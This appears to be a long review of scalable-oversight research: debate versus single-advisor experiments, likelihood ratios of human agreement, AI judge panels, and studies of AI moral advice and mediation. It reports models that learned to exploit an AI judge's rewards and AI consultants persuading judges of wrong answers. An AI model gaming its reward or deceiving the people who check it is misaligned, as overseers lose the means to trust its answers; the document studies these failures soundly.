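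In the companion article *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that every model they trained directly on an AI judge's rewards, without an opponent, learned to exploit the judge. They suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something in the training prevents it. If they are right, this applies to human raters too, but their evidence comes from AI judges and mathematics problems. Developers would discard the opponent used in debate training once training ended, so a user would still see a single answer with nobody arguing against it. The next section covers how human judges perform when they hear a debate themselves.

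### Why an old measurement may not fit a new model

If a firm measures how often its staff accept an AI's right and wrong answers, the results depend on both the staff and that particular model. The ratio of the two acceptance rates can change when the developer releases a new version, even if the staff judge answers the same way as before.

This can happen without the model becoming more misleading. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and staff accept 90% of its right answers. Half of its mistakes are easy to notice, and staff accept 20% of those. The other half look right, and staff accept 80%. Staff therefore accept 50% of wrong answers, and the likelihood ratio is 1.8 (90% divided by 50%). The developer then trains the model on people's approval, which corrects all the noticeable mistakes and leaves the others. The model is now right 90% of the time, but staff accept 80% of its remaining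 mistakes, so the ratio falls to about 1.13. A manager who knew the new accuracy but kept using the old ratio would think an accepted answer had a 94% chance of being right, when the true figure is 91%.

In that case the new model is still an improvement. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, people accepted wrong answers more often, with no gain in accuracy. The ratio can also rise, as it might if developers rewarded outcomes the way Liang and colleagues did. An observer therefore can't apply a standard discount to each new release.

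The firm's staff may still accept more of the model's wrong answers to the firm's questions, even though the developer trained it on other people's ratings of other questions. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had not supplied the ratings behind the general reward, yet they accepted more wrong answers from the model trained on it. Kenton and colleagues also found that gains in the judge's approval carried over to new problems better than gains in mathematical accuracy. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar across questions, while mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. To get a ratio that applies to the new model, the firm would have to collect mistakes that model makes and see how many its staff accept.

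## Debates before a human judge

In a full debate, the opponent argues in front of the person who has to decide, rather than only during the model's training. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. If it works, a person's agreement after hearing both sides should be better evidence that the answer is correct than agreement after hearing one.

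### How a debate works

Most of the experiments follow the same steps:

1. The judge reads a question with two possible answers, and often says how likely each one is.
2. Two advisors, usually copies of the same model, each receive one of the answers to defend.
3. They write their opening arguments without seeing each other's.
4. In later rounds, each advisor reads what the other has written and replies to it. In some versions, the judge can ask questions.
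5. After a fixed number of rounds, or when the judge has heard enough, the judge picks an answer.

Researchers usually compare debates with consultancies in which the advisor has the right answer half the time and the judge can ask questions.

A debate is a zero-sum game, because one advisor can win only if the other loses. The 2018 proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, an advisor who makes a false claim gives its opponent an easy way to win, so both advisors do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can.

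The judge should also have less to check. Suppose an argument has a thousand steps and one of them is wrong. No judge would check them all, but an opponent who has found the faulty step can point to it, and the judge then has to check only that step. Arnesen, Rein and Michael explain in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) that the original argument for debate borrows from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. With optimal debaters, a judge who can do only quick checks could settle questions far too hard for the judge to solve alone. In the experiments, judges read the whole exchange, and the debaters are far from optimal.

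An opponent attacks right answers as well as wrong ones, so a debate makes a judge's agreement more informative only if it reduces agreement with wrong answers by a larger proportion than agreement with right ones. If each debater is equally likely to have the right answer, the verdict of a judge who is right 80% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 80/20, or 4.

Debate could fail to lead the judge to the correct answer in several ways. A dishonest debater might build an argument so tangled that its opponent can't show the flaw in terms the judge can follow. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, look for rules that would prevent this. The judge might have biases that favour the wrong side, and a debater trained to win would learn to exploit them. The honest debater might have no evidence that the judge can verify. And if both debaters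 believe the same falsehood, neither will expose it.

Mathematical proofs about debate don't remove the problem of a fallible judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that these proofs treat the human's judgements as correct by definition, although a real person may carry out a check wrongly.

### Stories the judge has not read

In the first trials, debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about a story they had only a short time to read. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues found in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that longer debates worked better. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The questions were about science-fiction stories. The debaters had the full text, while the judge could see only the short quotations that the debaters chose to show,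 which the software marked as genuine. By the end of an average debate, the judge had seen 3.5% of the story.

Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a consultancy. Consultants who defended a wrong answer persuaded the judge 40% of the time. If half the consultants were defending right answers, judges must have accepted about 88% of those, which makes them about 2.2 times as likely to agree with a consultant who was right as with one who was wrong. After a debate, judges were about 5.3 times as likely to choose an answer if it was right as if it was wrong.

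Michael and colleagues read the cases where the judge answered wrongly. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge never got the key evidence out of the consultant. In 46% of the failed debates, the debater with the right answer had overlooked evidence that would have helped, and in a third of them the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, before either debater could reply.

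The judges' scores depended on the probability they gave to the right answer, with a small deduction for each extra round. A judge who said 50% and stopped at once would have scored −1. The average score was −0.89 after debates and −1.24 after consultancies. Judges of consultancies were usually right, but they were so overconfident when they were wrong that they would have scored better, on average, by saying 50% at once.

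Debate lost its advantage when GPT-4 did the arguing (78% accuracy, against 80% for consultancy). When GPT-4 was the consultant, judges accepted 74% of the right answers it defended and only 13% of the wrong ones. That ratio of 5.7 is higher than the 3.5 for a debate between two copies of GPT-4. One-sided advice can therefore be quite safe when the advisor, like GPT-4 here, is bad at defending falsehoods.

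*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports better debates from a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo. The model wrote sixteen versions of each argument, and a second copy of it picked the most persuasive one. Twenty-one human judges answered 47 questions about stories from the same collection. They were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help.

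Judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than those who only read the transcript. Michael and colleagues gave three explanations for succeeding where the short debates had failed: their judges could ask questions, their debates were longer, and their judges had no access to the story. This result weakens the first explanation, but the other two may still be right.

Questioning the consultant did not reliably protect judges either. In 74% of the consultancies that misled judges in Khan and colleagues' study, the judge had failed to get the decisive quotation from the consultant. A judge who asks for evidence against the consultant's answer and gets none can't tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. In a debate, the opponent has a strong incentive to present any such evidence.

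### Persuasive debaters and persuasive consultants

Khan and colleagues also asked what happens as advisors become more persuasive. They measured persuasiveness by how often judges chose an advisor's answer, which requires no answer key, and ran a tournament between 20 versions of the debaters. From the results they calculated ratings like those of chess players, with separate ratings for defending right and wrong answers. If the debater with the right answer is rated D points above its opponent, the odds that the judge picks the right answer are

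10^(D/400)

This is also the likelihood ratio of the verdict. A gap of 100 points gives a ratio of 1.8, and a gap of 300 points gives 5.6. If greater persuasive skill raised both ratings equally, the judge would be no more accurate.

In the tournament, more persuasive debaters had a larger advantage when they defended the right answer, and judges who heard them were more accurate. But as consultants became more persuasive, they improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones, and judges became less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that ordinary training had already made the models good at arguing for right answers, so they had more room to improve at deception. A consultant can deceive the judge unopposed, but a debater faces an opponent who can quote the same story.

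The judges in these comparisons were AI models, mainly GPT-4-Turbo, and the evidence from human judges is more limited. Khan and colleagues had people judge debates in which each of two less persuasive models argued against a copy of itself. People judged these debates less accurately than GPT-4-Turbo's, as the theory predicts. But the GPT-4-Turbo debates used different questions, and accuracy was almost the same for the two less persuasive models, even though AI judges had rated one well above the other. Michael and colleagues' results were also in the predicted direction. Replacing GPT-4 with skilled human advisors raised accuracy in debates from 78% to 84% and lowered it in consultancies from 80% to 74%, though each change could be due to chance.

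### When nothing is hidden from the judge

In both experiments, the debaters could read text that the judge could not, so part of the benefit may have come from the quotations rather than the arguing. Khan and colleagues tested this with an AI judge, which did best when the debaters could only quote, worse when they could quote and argue, and worst when they could only argue. Of the 16 human judges who filled in a questionnaire, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations.

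When an AI knows more than its user, the difference will often be in skill or general knowledge, and the AI will have no text to quote from. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and science questions where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. All the judges were AI models, most of them weaker than the debaters.

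When an article was hidden from the judge, debate usually beat answering alone, though giving the judge the article worked better still. When nothing was hidden, GPT-3.5 judged somewhat more accurately after a debate than alone, Gemini Pro 1.0 improved by an amount that could have been chance, and Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself, did worse. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of question, but Kenton and colleagues consider consultancy a weak comparison because the consultant is wrong half the time.

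A harder test for debate is to compare it with giving the judge a separate case for each answer, with no replies. Some of Recchia's evaluators read similar paired arguments before questioning the model. Recchia and colleagues report that when another team compared debate with several alternatives, this was the strongest of them. Some of the benefit of a debate may therefore come from hearing both cases rather than from the rebuttals.

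Kenton and colleagues also tested cases where the AI defended the answer it would have chosen itself, which is closer to ordinary advice. It chose correctly on 71–88% of questions, depending on the question type. In a consultancy, the AI convinced the judge about as often when it was wrong as when it was right, so agreement had a ratio of about 1. With an opponent present, the judge accepted somewhat fewer right answers and far fewer wrong ones. But on questions with a hidden article, judges were more accurate overall after a consultancy than after a debate.

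An example with invented acceptance rates shows how these results can be consistent. Suppose the AI is right 88% of the time, and in a consultancy the judge accepts 90% of its answers, whether right or wrong. The judge is then right about 80% of the time, but the probability that an accepted answer is right is still 88%. Suppose that when the AI faces an opponent, the judge accepts 82% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones. The judge's accuracy falls to 79%, but the probability that the AI is right is now 93% when the judge accepts its answer and 71% when the judge rejects it. A firm that ranked the two arrangements by the judges' accuracy would choose the consultancy, where the judge's decision provides no evidence about whether the AI is right.

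### Judges who already hold a view

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which people already have opinions to defend, unlike an unfamiliar story. They recruited 68 Americans, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half of whom were sceptical of it, and asked them to judge whether specific claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Either two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim over three rounds, or one copy argued for a side chosen at random. In both cases the AI had sources to cite.

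Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues stress that debate's advantage over consultancy was larger among people with mainstream beliefs (15.2 points) than among sceptics (4.7 points, which could be chance). Debate improved accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The advantage differed because of consultancy, after which mainstream participants became 7.5 points less accurate and sceptics 5 points more accurate. The experiment doesn't explain why a single advisor would affect the groups so differently, and the difference between them may be chance.

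Rahman and colleagues recorded what each person thought before the conversation, so their counts show how often people agreed with the consultant at the start and at the end, and how often they switched to its answer.

| | Consultant right | Consultant wrong | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed before the conversation | 61.9% | 39.1% | 1.58 |
| Agreed at the end | 83.9% | 62.6% | 1.34 |
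| Switched to the consultant's answer | 28.4% | 30.9% | 0.92 |

People who first doubted the consultant came to agree with it more often when it was right (74.7%) than when it was wrong (50.7%), but as in Liu and colleagues' quiz, more people doubted it to begin with when it was wrong. Talking to the consultant made people's final agreement weaker evidence than their initial opinion had been. Debate made agreement stronger evidence, raising the ratio from 1.7 to 2.3.

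Debate helped most by keeping people who were already right from switching to a wrong answer. Mainstream participants made that switch in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. People's confidence was also a better indicator of whether they were right after a debate than after a consultancy. Their scores averaged 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, on a measure where lower is better and someone who always said 50% would get 0.25.

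### Ten scientific topics

The newest experiment of this kind used topics on which people hold weaker opinions. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on ten scientific and technological developments, such as nuclear fusion, exoplanets and supersonic aircraft. Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that humans have or have not built aircraft that fly reliably at the speed of sound. About half chose the false one.

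Each participant then judged a more specific pair of statements. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false one was that it paid for exploratory research and then gave up because the idea was not viable. Someone who believes that no such aircraft ever flew will naturally prefer the false statement. Participants chose a statement, rated their confidence, either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy, and then chose again.

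Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who read a debate, but went from 51.3% to 48.8% among the 80 who had a consultancy. If the consultant was right half the time, an accuracy this close to 50% means people accepted its right answers about as often as its wrong ones, a ratio of about 1.

The contrast is less clear than the two changes suggest. The debate group happened to start ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The final figures are only nine points apart, a difference that could be due to chance in groups of this size. Even the 57.6% is not reliably above the 50% expected from guessing.

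The changes of mind are more convincing. After a debate, 19 of the 54 people who had been wrong switched to the right answer (35%), while only 4 of the 38 who had been right switched to the wrong one (11%). After a consultancy, the figures were 41% and 44%. People with a single advisor therefore changed their minds more often, but they were about as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one. Their average confidence rating also rose more, by 16 points compared with 10 after a debate.

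Among participants who began with a false general belief, accuracy on the specific question rose from 20.0% to 44.4% after debate, so most of them still ended up wrong.

If a debate gives people insight, it should also help them with related questions. Carro and colleagues tested this by asking another 89 people about a different part of the same topic after the debate. For example, someone who had read about American policy might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the question before the debate and 58.4% on the new question after it. After correction for the number of tests, the 58.4% was not significantly different from chance (p = 1.0), and its plausible range was 49% to 67%.

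Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over, because people did about as well on the new question as the other group had done on the one under debate. But their estimate of the difference ranges from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the result does not establish that understanding transferred. Even a clearer rise could have come from learning facts rather than understanding the argument. A participant who has learned only that Concorde carried passengers can answer the question about the accident without having followed the argument about policy.

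### Votes and discussions among judges

A single judge's verdict after these debates was weak evidence, and several verdicts together may be stronger. Carro and colleagues sorted participants who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three, whose members never met, and calculated how each group would have voted. A simple majority would have been right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When each vote counted in proportion to the person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. After the debate, weighting gave the right answer in only two more of the 72 groups than a simple majority did.

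Voting exaggerates whatever tendency the judges already have. If three people are each right with probability a and make independent mistakes, their majority is right with probability

a³ + 3a²(1 − a)

If each judge is right 45% of the time, the majority is right about 43% of the time. If each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time. A debate that raises individual accuracy from just below half to somewhat above it will therefore look more effective when researchers count group decisions. In these votes, individual accuracy rose by 13 points and majority accuracy by 19. Khan and colleagues' judges were already much more accurate, and pooling up to six of their votes by confidence raised accuracy after debates from 88% to 95–98%.

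Discussion was less useful, as it raised people's confidence without making them more accurate. In another part of the experiment, Carro and colleagues had people read a debate, answer alone and then talk it over in a chat room with one to three others for a few minutes. Accuracy was 63.0% before the talk and 62.2% after it, while average confidence rose from 65.8% to 71.1%.

Carro and colleagues used panels of AI judges to study who gives way to whom. They instructed each judge to hold a general belief that was either true or false, showed the panel a debate and let the judges deliberate. The table shows how often a judge in the minority switched to the majority's answer.

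| Panel of AI judges | Minority was right | Minority was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three mixed judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven mixed judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels of identical models, judges who were right had reported more confidence than judges who were wrong, but they gave way more often. Requiring a consensus made this worse, and the accuracy of three-judge panels fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In mixed panels, the judges who were wrong gave way more often. The contrast between identical and mixed panels was clear with seven judges but could be due to chance with three.

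This is weak evidence that falsehoods are more persuasive. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the judges with false beliefs may have followed their instructions more rigidly. The mixed panels combined different models with different invented personalities, so either could have caused the difference. None of these judges were people. Still, a firm that asks seven copies of one model to review an answer should be wary when they all agree, because the others may have persuaded a copy that spotted an error to change its answer.

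### What a verdict is worth

The table compares the experiments that used human judges, on the assumption that consultants were right half the time. It gives a range for Khan and colleagues' consultancies because the ratio depends on how the judges' errors were split between consultants who were right and consultants who were wrong.

| Experiment and advisors | Accuracy after debate | Ratio | Accuracy after consultancy | Ratio |
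|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, people | 84% | 5.3 | 74% | 2.2 |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | 78% | 3.5 | 80% | 5.7 |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | 88% | 7.3 | 78% | 2.3–3.5 |
| Rahman and colleagues, GPT-4o | 70.1% | 2.3 | 60.0% | 1.3 |
| Carro and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 | 57.6% | 1.4 | 48.8% | about 1 |

Except in the case of GPT-4, people's agreement with an answer was better evidence that it was correct after a debate than after one-sided advice (a consultancy). The size of this advantage depends on how reliable the AI already is. If an AI is right 90% of the time and people respond as they did in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, their agreement raises the probability that it is right to about 95% after a debate and 92% after a consultancy. Their rejection lowers it to about 79% in both cases, so adding an opponent makes only their agreement more informative.

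The ratios fall from the story experiments to the later ones, although the models improved. The subjects and judges differ too much to explain this firmly, but the quality of the evidence probably matters. In the story experiments, software guaranteed that the quotations were genuine. Khan and colleagues warn that without such a guarantee, a debater with the wrong answer could invent an account in which that answer is right. They expect useful debates to depend on evidence that the judge can verify. Someone asking whether to change jobs or which supplier will be reliable may have little such evidence.

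The judges were also better prepared than most users. Khan and colleagues trained 30 people and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and explained their decisions best. Michael and colleagues told judges the right answer after every debate so they could learn from their mistakes. In all four studies, one of the two answers was right. In ordinary use, the AI's recommendation and the alternative may both be wrong, and the judge would then be choosing whichever wrong answer was better defended.

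Other conditions may have made the wrong side weaker than it would be in practice. Developers had trained the models to be honest, which may have handicapped the copy defending a falsehood. Michael and colleagues concede that their human debaters may have missed dishonest strategies that a stronger debater would find. The gap in skill between advisor and judge may also grow. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites other researchers' comparison of ways to supervise AI in four games. Debate worked best at a given gap in skill, but every method worked less often as the supervised system became stronger.

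Most users ask one model a question and get one answer rather than a debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* compares this arrangement to consultancy. A user can ask a second model, or a fresh copy of the first, to argue the other side. The experimenters told their debaters which answer to defend and, in the story experiments, let them look up the evidence for it. But in ordinary use, the opponent may have learned the same mistake as the model it is supposed to correct.

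Suppose that after a debate, judges accept 85% of an AI's right answers and 15% of the wrong answers that its opponent recognizes as wrong. If the opponent recognizes every wrong answer, judges are about 5.7 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. If the opponent shares half of the AI's mistakes, and judges accept 60% of those because the objections are weak, they accept 37.5% of wrong answers overall and the ratio drops to about 2.3. A model from another developer would make a better opponent, provided it doesn't make the same mistakes.

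## Moral and personal advice, where there is no answer key

Most of the experiments so far relied on an answer key. No answer key exists for whether a parent should accept a promotion that would leave less time for their children. An AI can still recommend one option, and the parent may agree after thinking it over. Whether their agreement is evidence that the advice was good depends partly on what makes such advice good.

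### Two claims about agreement

On one view, moral and personal questions have correct answers that don't depend on anyone's opinion. If so, the parent's agreement after deliberation can be evidence of the correct answer, but nobody can directly measure how strong that evidence is.

On the other view, an answer is correct because the person would endorse it after ideal deliberation. *On the limits of idealized values* discusses a popular form of this view, *idealizing subjectivism*, which holds that what you should value depends on what an idealized version of you would value. *Ideal-observer theories* are similar, but they appeal to how someone would respond under conditions such as full information and impartiality.

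Such deliberation might follow reflective equilibrium, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls. A person starts with judgements they made in good conditions and looks for principles that would explain them. Someone may believe that promises always bind, but also that a father may break a lunch promise to take his child to hospital. They have to revise either the principle or the judgement, and they continue until the two fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that in the wide version, which Rawls favoured, they must also consider rival principles and the arguments for them. A philosopher can treat this method as the best way to discover independent moral truths, or can hold that a moral view is correct because it survives the method.

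A ten-minute conversation with a chatbot is not much like ideal deliberation or wide reflective equilibrium. In *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Ben-Moshe builds on Adam Smith's idea of an impartial spectator. In his account, people's responses set the standard only under the conditions the theory specifies, so the responses of actual people who don't meet those conditions have no such authority.

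Even on the second view, the parent's actual agreement is only evidence of what they would endorse after ideal deliberation. That agreement supports the advice only if the parent is more likely to accept advice they would ideally endorse than advice they wouldn't. On the second view, though, the correct answer can vary from person to person, so an AI that tells two parents to accept a promotion could be right about one and wrong about the other.

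### When to trust your later opinion

Someone about to discuss a decision with an AI might think they should trust whatever they believe afterwards, because they will know more by then. Elga examines this idea through the *Reflection Principle*, under which people should treat their future self as an expert. For example, if you knew that tomorrow you would give rain a 25% chance, you should give it the same chance now.

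The principle fails if you will have lost information. Elga's example is Joe, who had sushi for breakfast and expects to have forgotten this in a year. Joe shouldn't doubt his breakfast now because he will doubt it later. Elga's solution is to treat the future self like any other advisor who lacks some of your evidence:

P(H | I have P′ at time t) = P′(H | X)

P stands for your present probabilities, P′ for those you may have later, H for the claim in question, and X for what you know now but won't know then. Under the formula, you adopt the later opinion after correcting it for the information you will have lost.

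It also assumes that the future self will reason well. Elga describes Bob, who expects that at midnight he will be drunk and confident that he can drive. That confidence gives him no good reason to think he will be fit to drive. In less extreme cases, Elga recommends partial trust. He says a person should set aside their reasoning about the disputed question and ask which self would probably be right, given what they know about the circumstances in which each forms an opinion.

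Suppose the parent is about to talk to an AI whose developer has instructed it to recommend promotions. They will probably know more afterwards, and nothing obvious will impair their judgment. But the AI will have selected the arguments, and if the parent takes them for a fair sample, they will judge badly without noticing. They may also lose sight of something that matters to them now, such as how unhappy they were the last time they worked every weekend. If they expect the AI to convince them regardless of the promotion's merits, that expectation gives them no reason to favour the promotion now.

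The best time to ask this is before the conversation, because a persuaded person may judge the persuasion too kindly. Elga says that after a dramatic change of outlook, such as a religious conversion, people should heavily discount their earlier opinions, since they now think their earlier self was wrong about many related matters. A persuader who changes enough of the parent's views about work and family can therefore give the parent what look like good reasons to dismiss their earlier doubts. Elga accepts that the earlier and later selves may inevitably distrust each other.

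### Opposite advice from the same chatbot

An early experiment found that many people would endorse either of two opposite moral answers, depending on which one ChatGPT had given. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five (*ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, 2023). ChatGPT argued for the sacrifice in some conversations and against it in others, although the researchers varied only the wording of the question.

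The researchers showed each participant one of ChatGPT's answers before asking for a judgement on a trolley dilemma. In one version, the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people is to push a stranger off a bridge into its path. In the other, someone can switch the trolley to a track where it will kill one person instead of five. In half the conditions, the researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT, and in the other half to an unnamed moral advisor.

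The advice influenced judgements in both dilemmas, and in the bridge dilemma it reversed the majority view. When ChatGPT recommended pushing the stranger, 63% of participants thought pushing was right, compared with 25% when it recommended against it. The figures for the moral advisor were 72% and 17%.

Even without an answer key, these numbers limit how informative agreement can have been. Participants accepted ChatGPT's advice 63% of the time when it favoured pushing and 75% of the time when it opposed it. The likelihood ratio of agreement is therefore 63/75, or 0.84, if pushing is right for everyone, and 75/63, or 1.19, if pushing is wrong for everyone. Both ratios are close to 1, so agreement is weak evidence about whether the advice was right.

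Agreement could be more informative if the correct answer depends on what each person would endorse after ideal deliberation. If nobody reacts against advice, 25% of participants would have favoured pushing regardless of what ChatGPT recommended, 37% would have opposed it regardless, and 38% would have gone along with either recommendation. In the best case, the 62% with firm views already hold the view they would reach after ideal deliberation, so they accept only advice that is right for them. The other 38% accept all advice. Agreement is then about 2.6 times as likely when the advice is right for a person (100%) as when it is wrong (38%). This ratio is an upper limit, because some of the firm views would probably not survive ideal deliberation.

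80% of participants said they would have made the same judgement without advice. This is weak evidence that they misjudged the advice's influence. If 38% of people go along with any advice, about half of them will by chance receive advice that matches what they would have thought anyway, so only about 19% will have changed their judgement. Better evidence is that the judgements participants said they would have made alone also leaned towards the advice they had read. ChatGPT influenced these imagined judgements no less than the real ones.

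Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 of 1,851 participants who correctly identified both the advice and its source. The advice may have had less effect on people who paid less attention to it. In two studies with 1,925 people, reported in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024), ChatGPT's advice affected decisions about as much as an expert's did, but some decisions were harder to influence, particularly those based on negative emotions.

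Newer models may give more consistent moral advice without giving better advice. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which language models consistently favoured inaction in moral dilemmas and tended to answer "no" more often than "yes". A model with a stable bias would push all its users in the same direction, and their agreement could look like a moral consensus.

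### Whether the reasons matter

People who accept moral advice because they find its reasons convincing come closer to ideal deliberation than people who adopt only the conclusion. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) repeated the bridge dilemma with 1,269 people and removed the argument from half of the advice to find out how much the reasons influenced people's judgments. The table shows how many people thought pushing the stranger was right.

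| Advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT, without reasons | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Moral advisor, with reasons | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral advisor, without reasons | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

The reasons made no significant difference. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing a painful choice welcome any advice that relieves them of it, and justify their judgement afterwards. People who followed the advice also rated the same text more plausible when they thought it came from ChatGPT.

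*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) studied moral advice about everyday conflicts between self-interest and concern for others, rather than trolley dilemmas, which few people ever face. In one conflict, a person has promised to sell a laptop to their uncle for $200, then discovers they could get $300 for it online. In the first of three experiments, participants put more trust in advice-givers they thought were human, but advice labelled as AI shifted their judgements just as much. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, likewise found that people trusted AI moral advisors less than human ones but still tended to move towards the AI's advice.

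In the second experiment, 490 people first tried out a chatbot that gave either sensible or absurd advice. For someone whose teammates weren't doing their share, one absurd reply recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant. Participants rated the absurd chatbot as much less trustworthy, yet its later advice on a moral dilemma influenced them as much as the sensible chatbot's did.

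The third experiment, with 663 people, varied the reasons given for the selfish option. A recommendation that merely restated the dilemma moved people about 7 points toward that option on a 100-point scale, and one with good reasons was no more persuasive. Absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and feel underappreciated, moved people about 7 points away from it. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to moral advice if it "seems good enough". They think this is a poor way to treat moral advice, partly because it doesn't improve people's own moral understanding.

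The finding doesn't prove that participants ignored reasons. The main reason to break the promise to the uncle is the extra $100, which participants already knew about. A recommendation without reasons may have led some of them to give that reason more weight. But an observer who saw only their final judgements couldn't tell these people from those who had deferred to the recommendation.

### Sharing a decision or sharing the reasons

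An advisor can recommend the decision a person favours for reasons the person rejects, or argue from the person's values for the opposite decision. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, asked 121 people to choose between these two kinds of advisor. Participants completed a questionnaire about their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas, each a conflict between two values. The researchers took a participant's favoured decision to be the option that served the value the participant had rated higher.

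One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. For someone who values caring for others more than achievement, the three chatbots gave this advice:

- Go, because being there shows that you care.
- Go, because it shows competence and strengthens your reputation.
- Stay at home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself.

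When participants chose which advisor they would want to ask about a similar decision, 40% of the time they picked the one that shared their values but recommended the other option. They picked the one that matched both their values and their decision 31% of the time, and the one that matched only their decision 29%. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want to hear alternatives argued from values they hold.

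Two features of the design weaken this explanation. Two of the three advisors recommended the favoured decision, so participants who wanted to hear it were split between them. Together, those two advisors received 60% of the choices. The researchers also never asked participants what they would do themselves. Some may have disagreed with the decision their questionnaire answers implied, and picked the third advisor because they agreed with its recommendation.

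The preference weakened when participants considered the same advisors for new tasks without seeing what they would recommend. Choices shifted towards the advisor that had matched both values and decision. The share of people who refused to use any advisor also rose, from 12% for consulting it to 27% for having it draft a message and 38% for letting it act for them. These choices were hypothetical and the drafting tasks involved different situations, but being willing to hear an AI's advice is still different from being willing to let it act.

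For every dilemma, a language model could use either value to argue for either decision, and human readers could usually tell which value it had used and which decision it recommended. An AI that sincerely appeals to a parent's love for their children can therefore recommend refusing the promotion to be with them or accepting it to provide for them. Even a parent who agrees for their own reasons may have been open to the opposite conclusion.

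### A mediator that looks for agreement

An AI can mediate a group discussion by looking for a position that everyone will accept, instead of arguing for one of its own. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues describe the Habermas Machine, a mediator of this kind that they built at Google DeepMind. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

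Groups of about five people considered political questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote an opinion. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system treated the predicted rankings as votes and selected the winning statements. The members then ranked and criticised the statements, and the system produced revised versions.

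Members preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. Their own positions also converged. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side, so a group split 80% to 20% would score 60. The average score rose by about eight points, equivalent to one person changing sides for every five groups. Among the first set of participants, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not increase in separate groups whose members read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator.

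The mediation therefore did more than expose people to other views. The effect may not have depended on AI, since an exploratory analysis found similar convergence when a human mediator's statement had won. People can also endorse a statement without holding the view in it. Tessler and colleagues point out that they may do so because the statement describes their disagreement fairly.

Convergence within a group is weak evidence that its members moved towards a better answer. The developers trained the system to win endorsement, and it did not check facts, so ill-informed opinions could produce an ill-informed statement. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) says that the original design deliberately set aside the quality of the opinions. Majorities also grew more often than minorities did. Two groups that began with narrow majorities on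 opposite sides could each have become unanimous. If the question has a single correct answer, at least one of those groups would be wrong.

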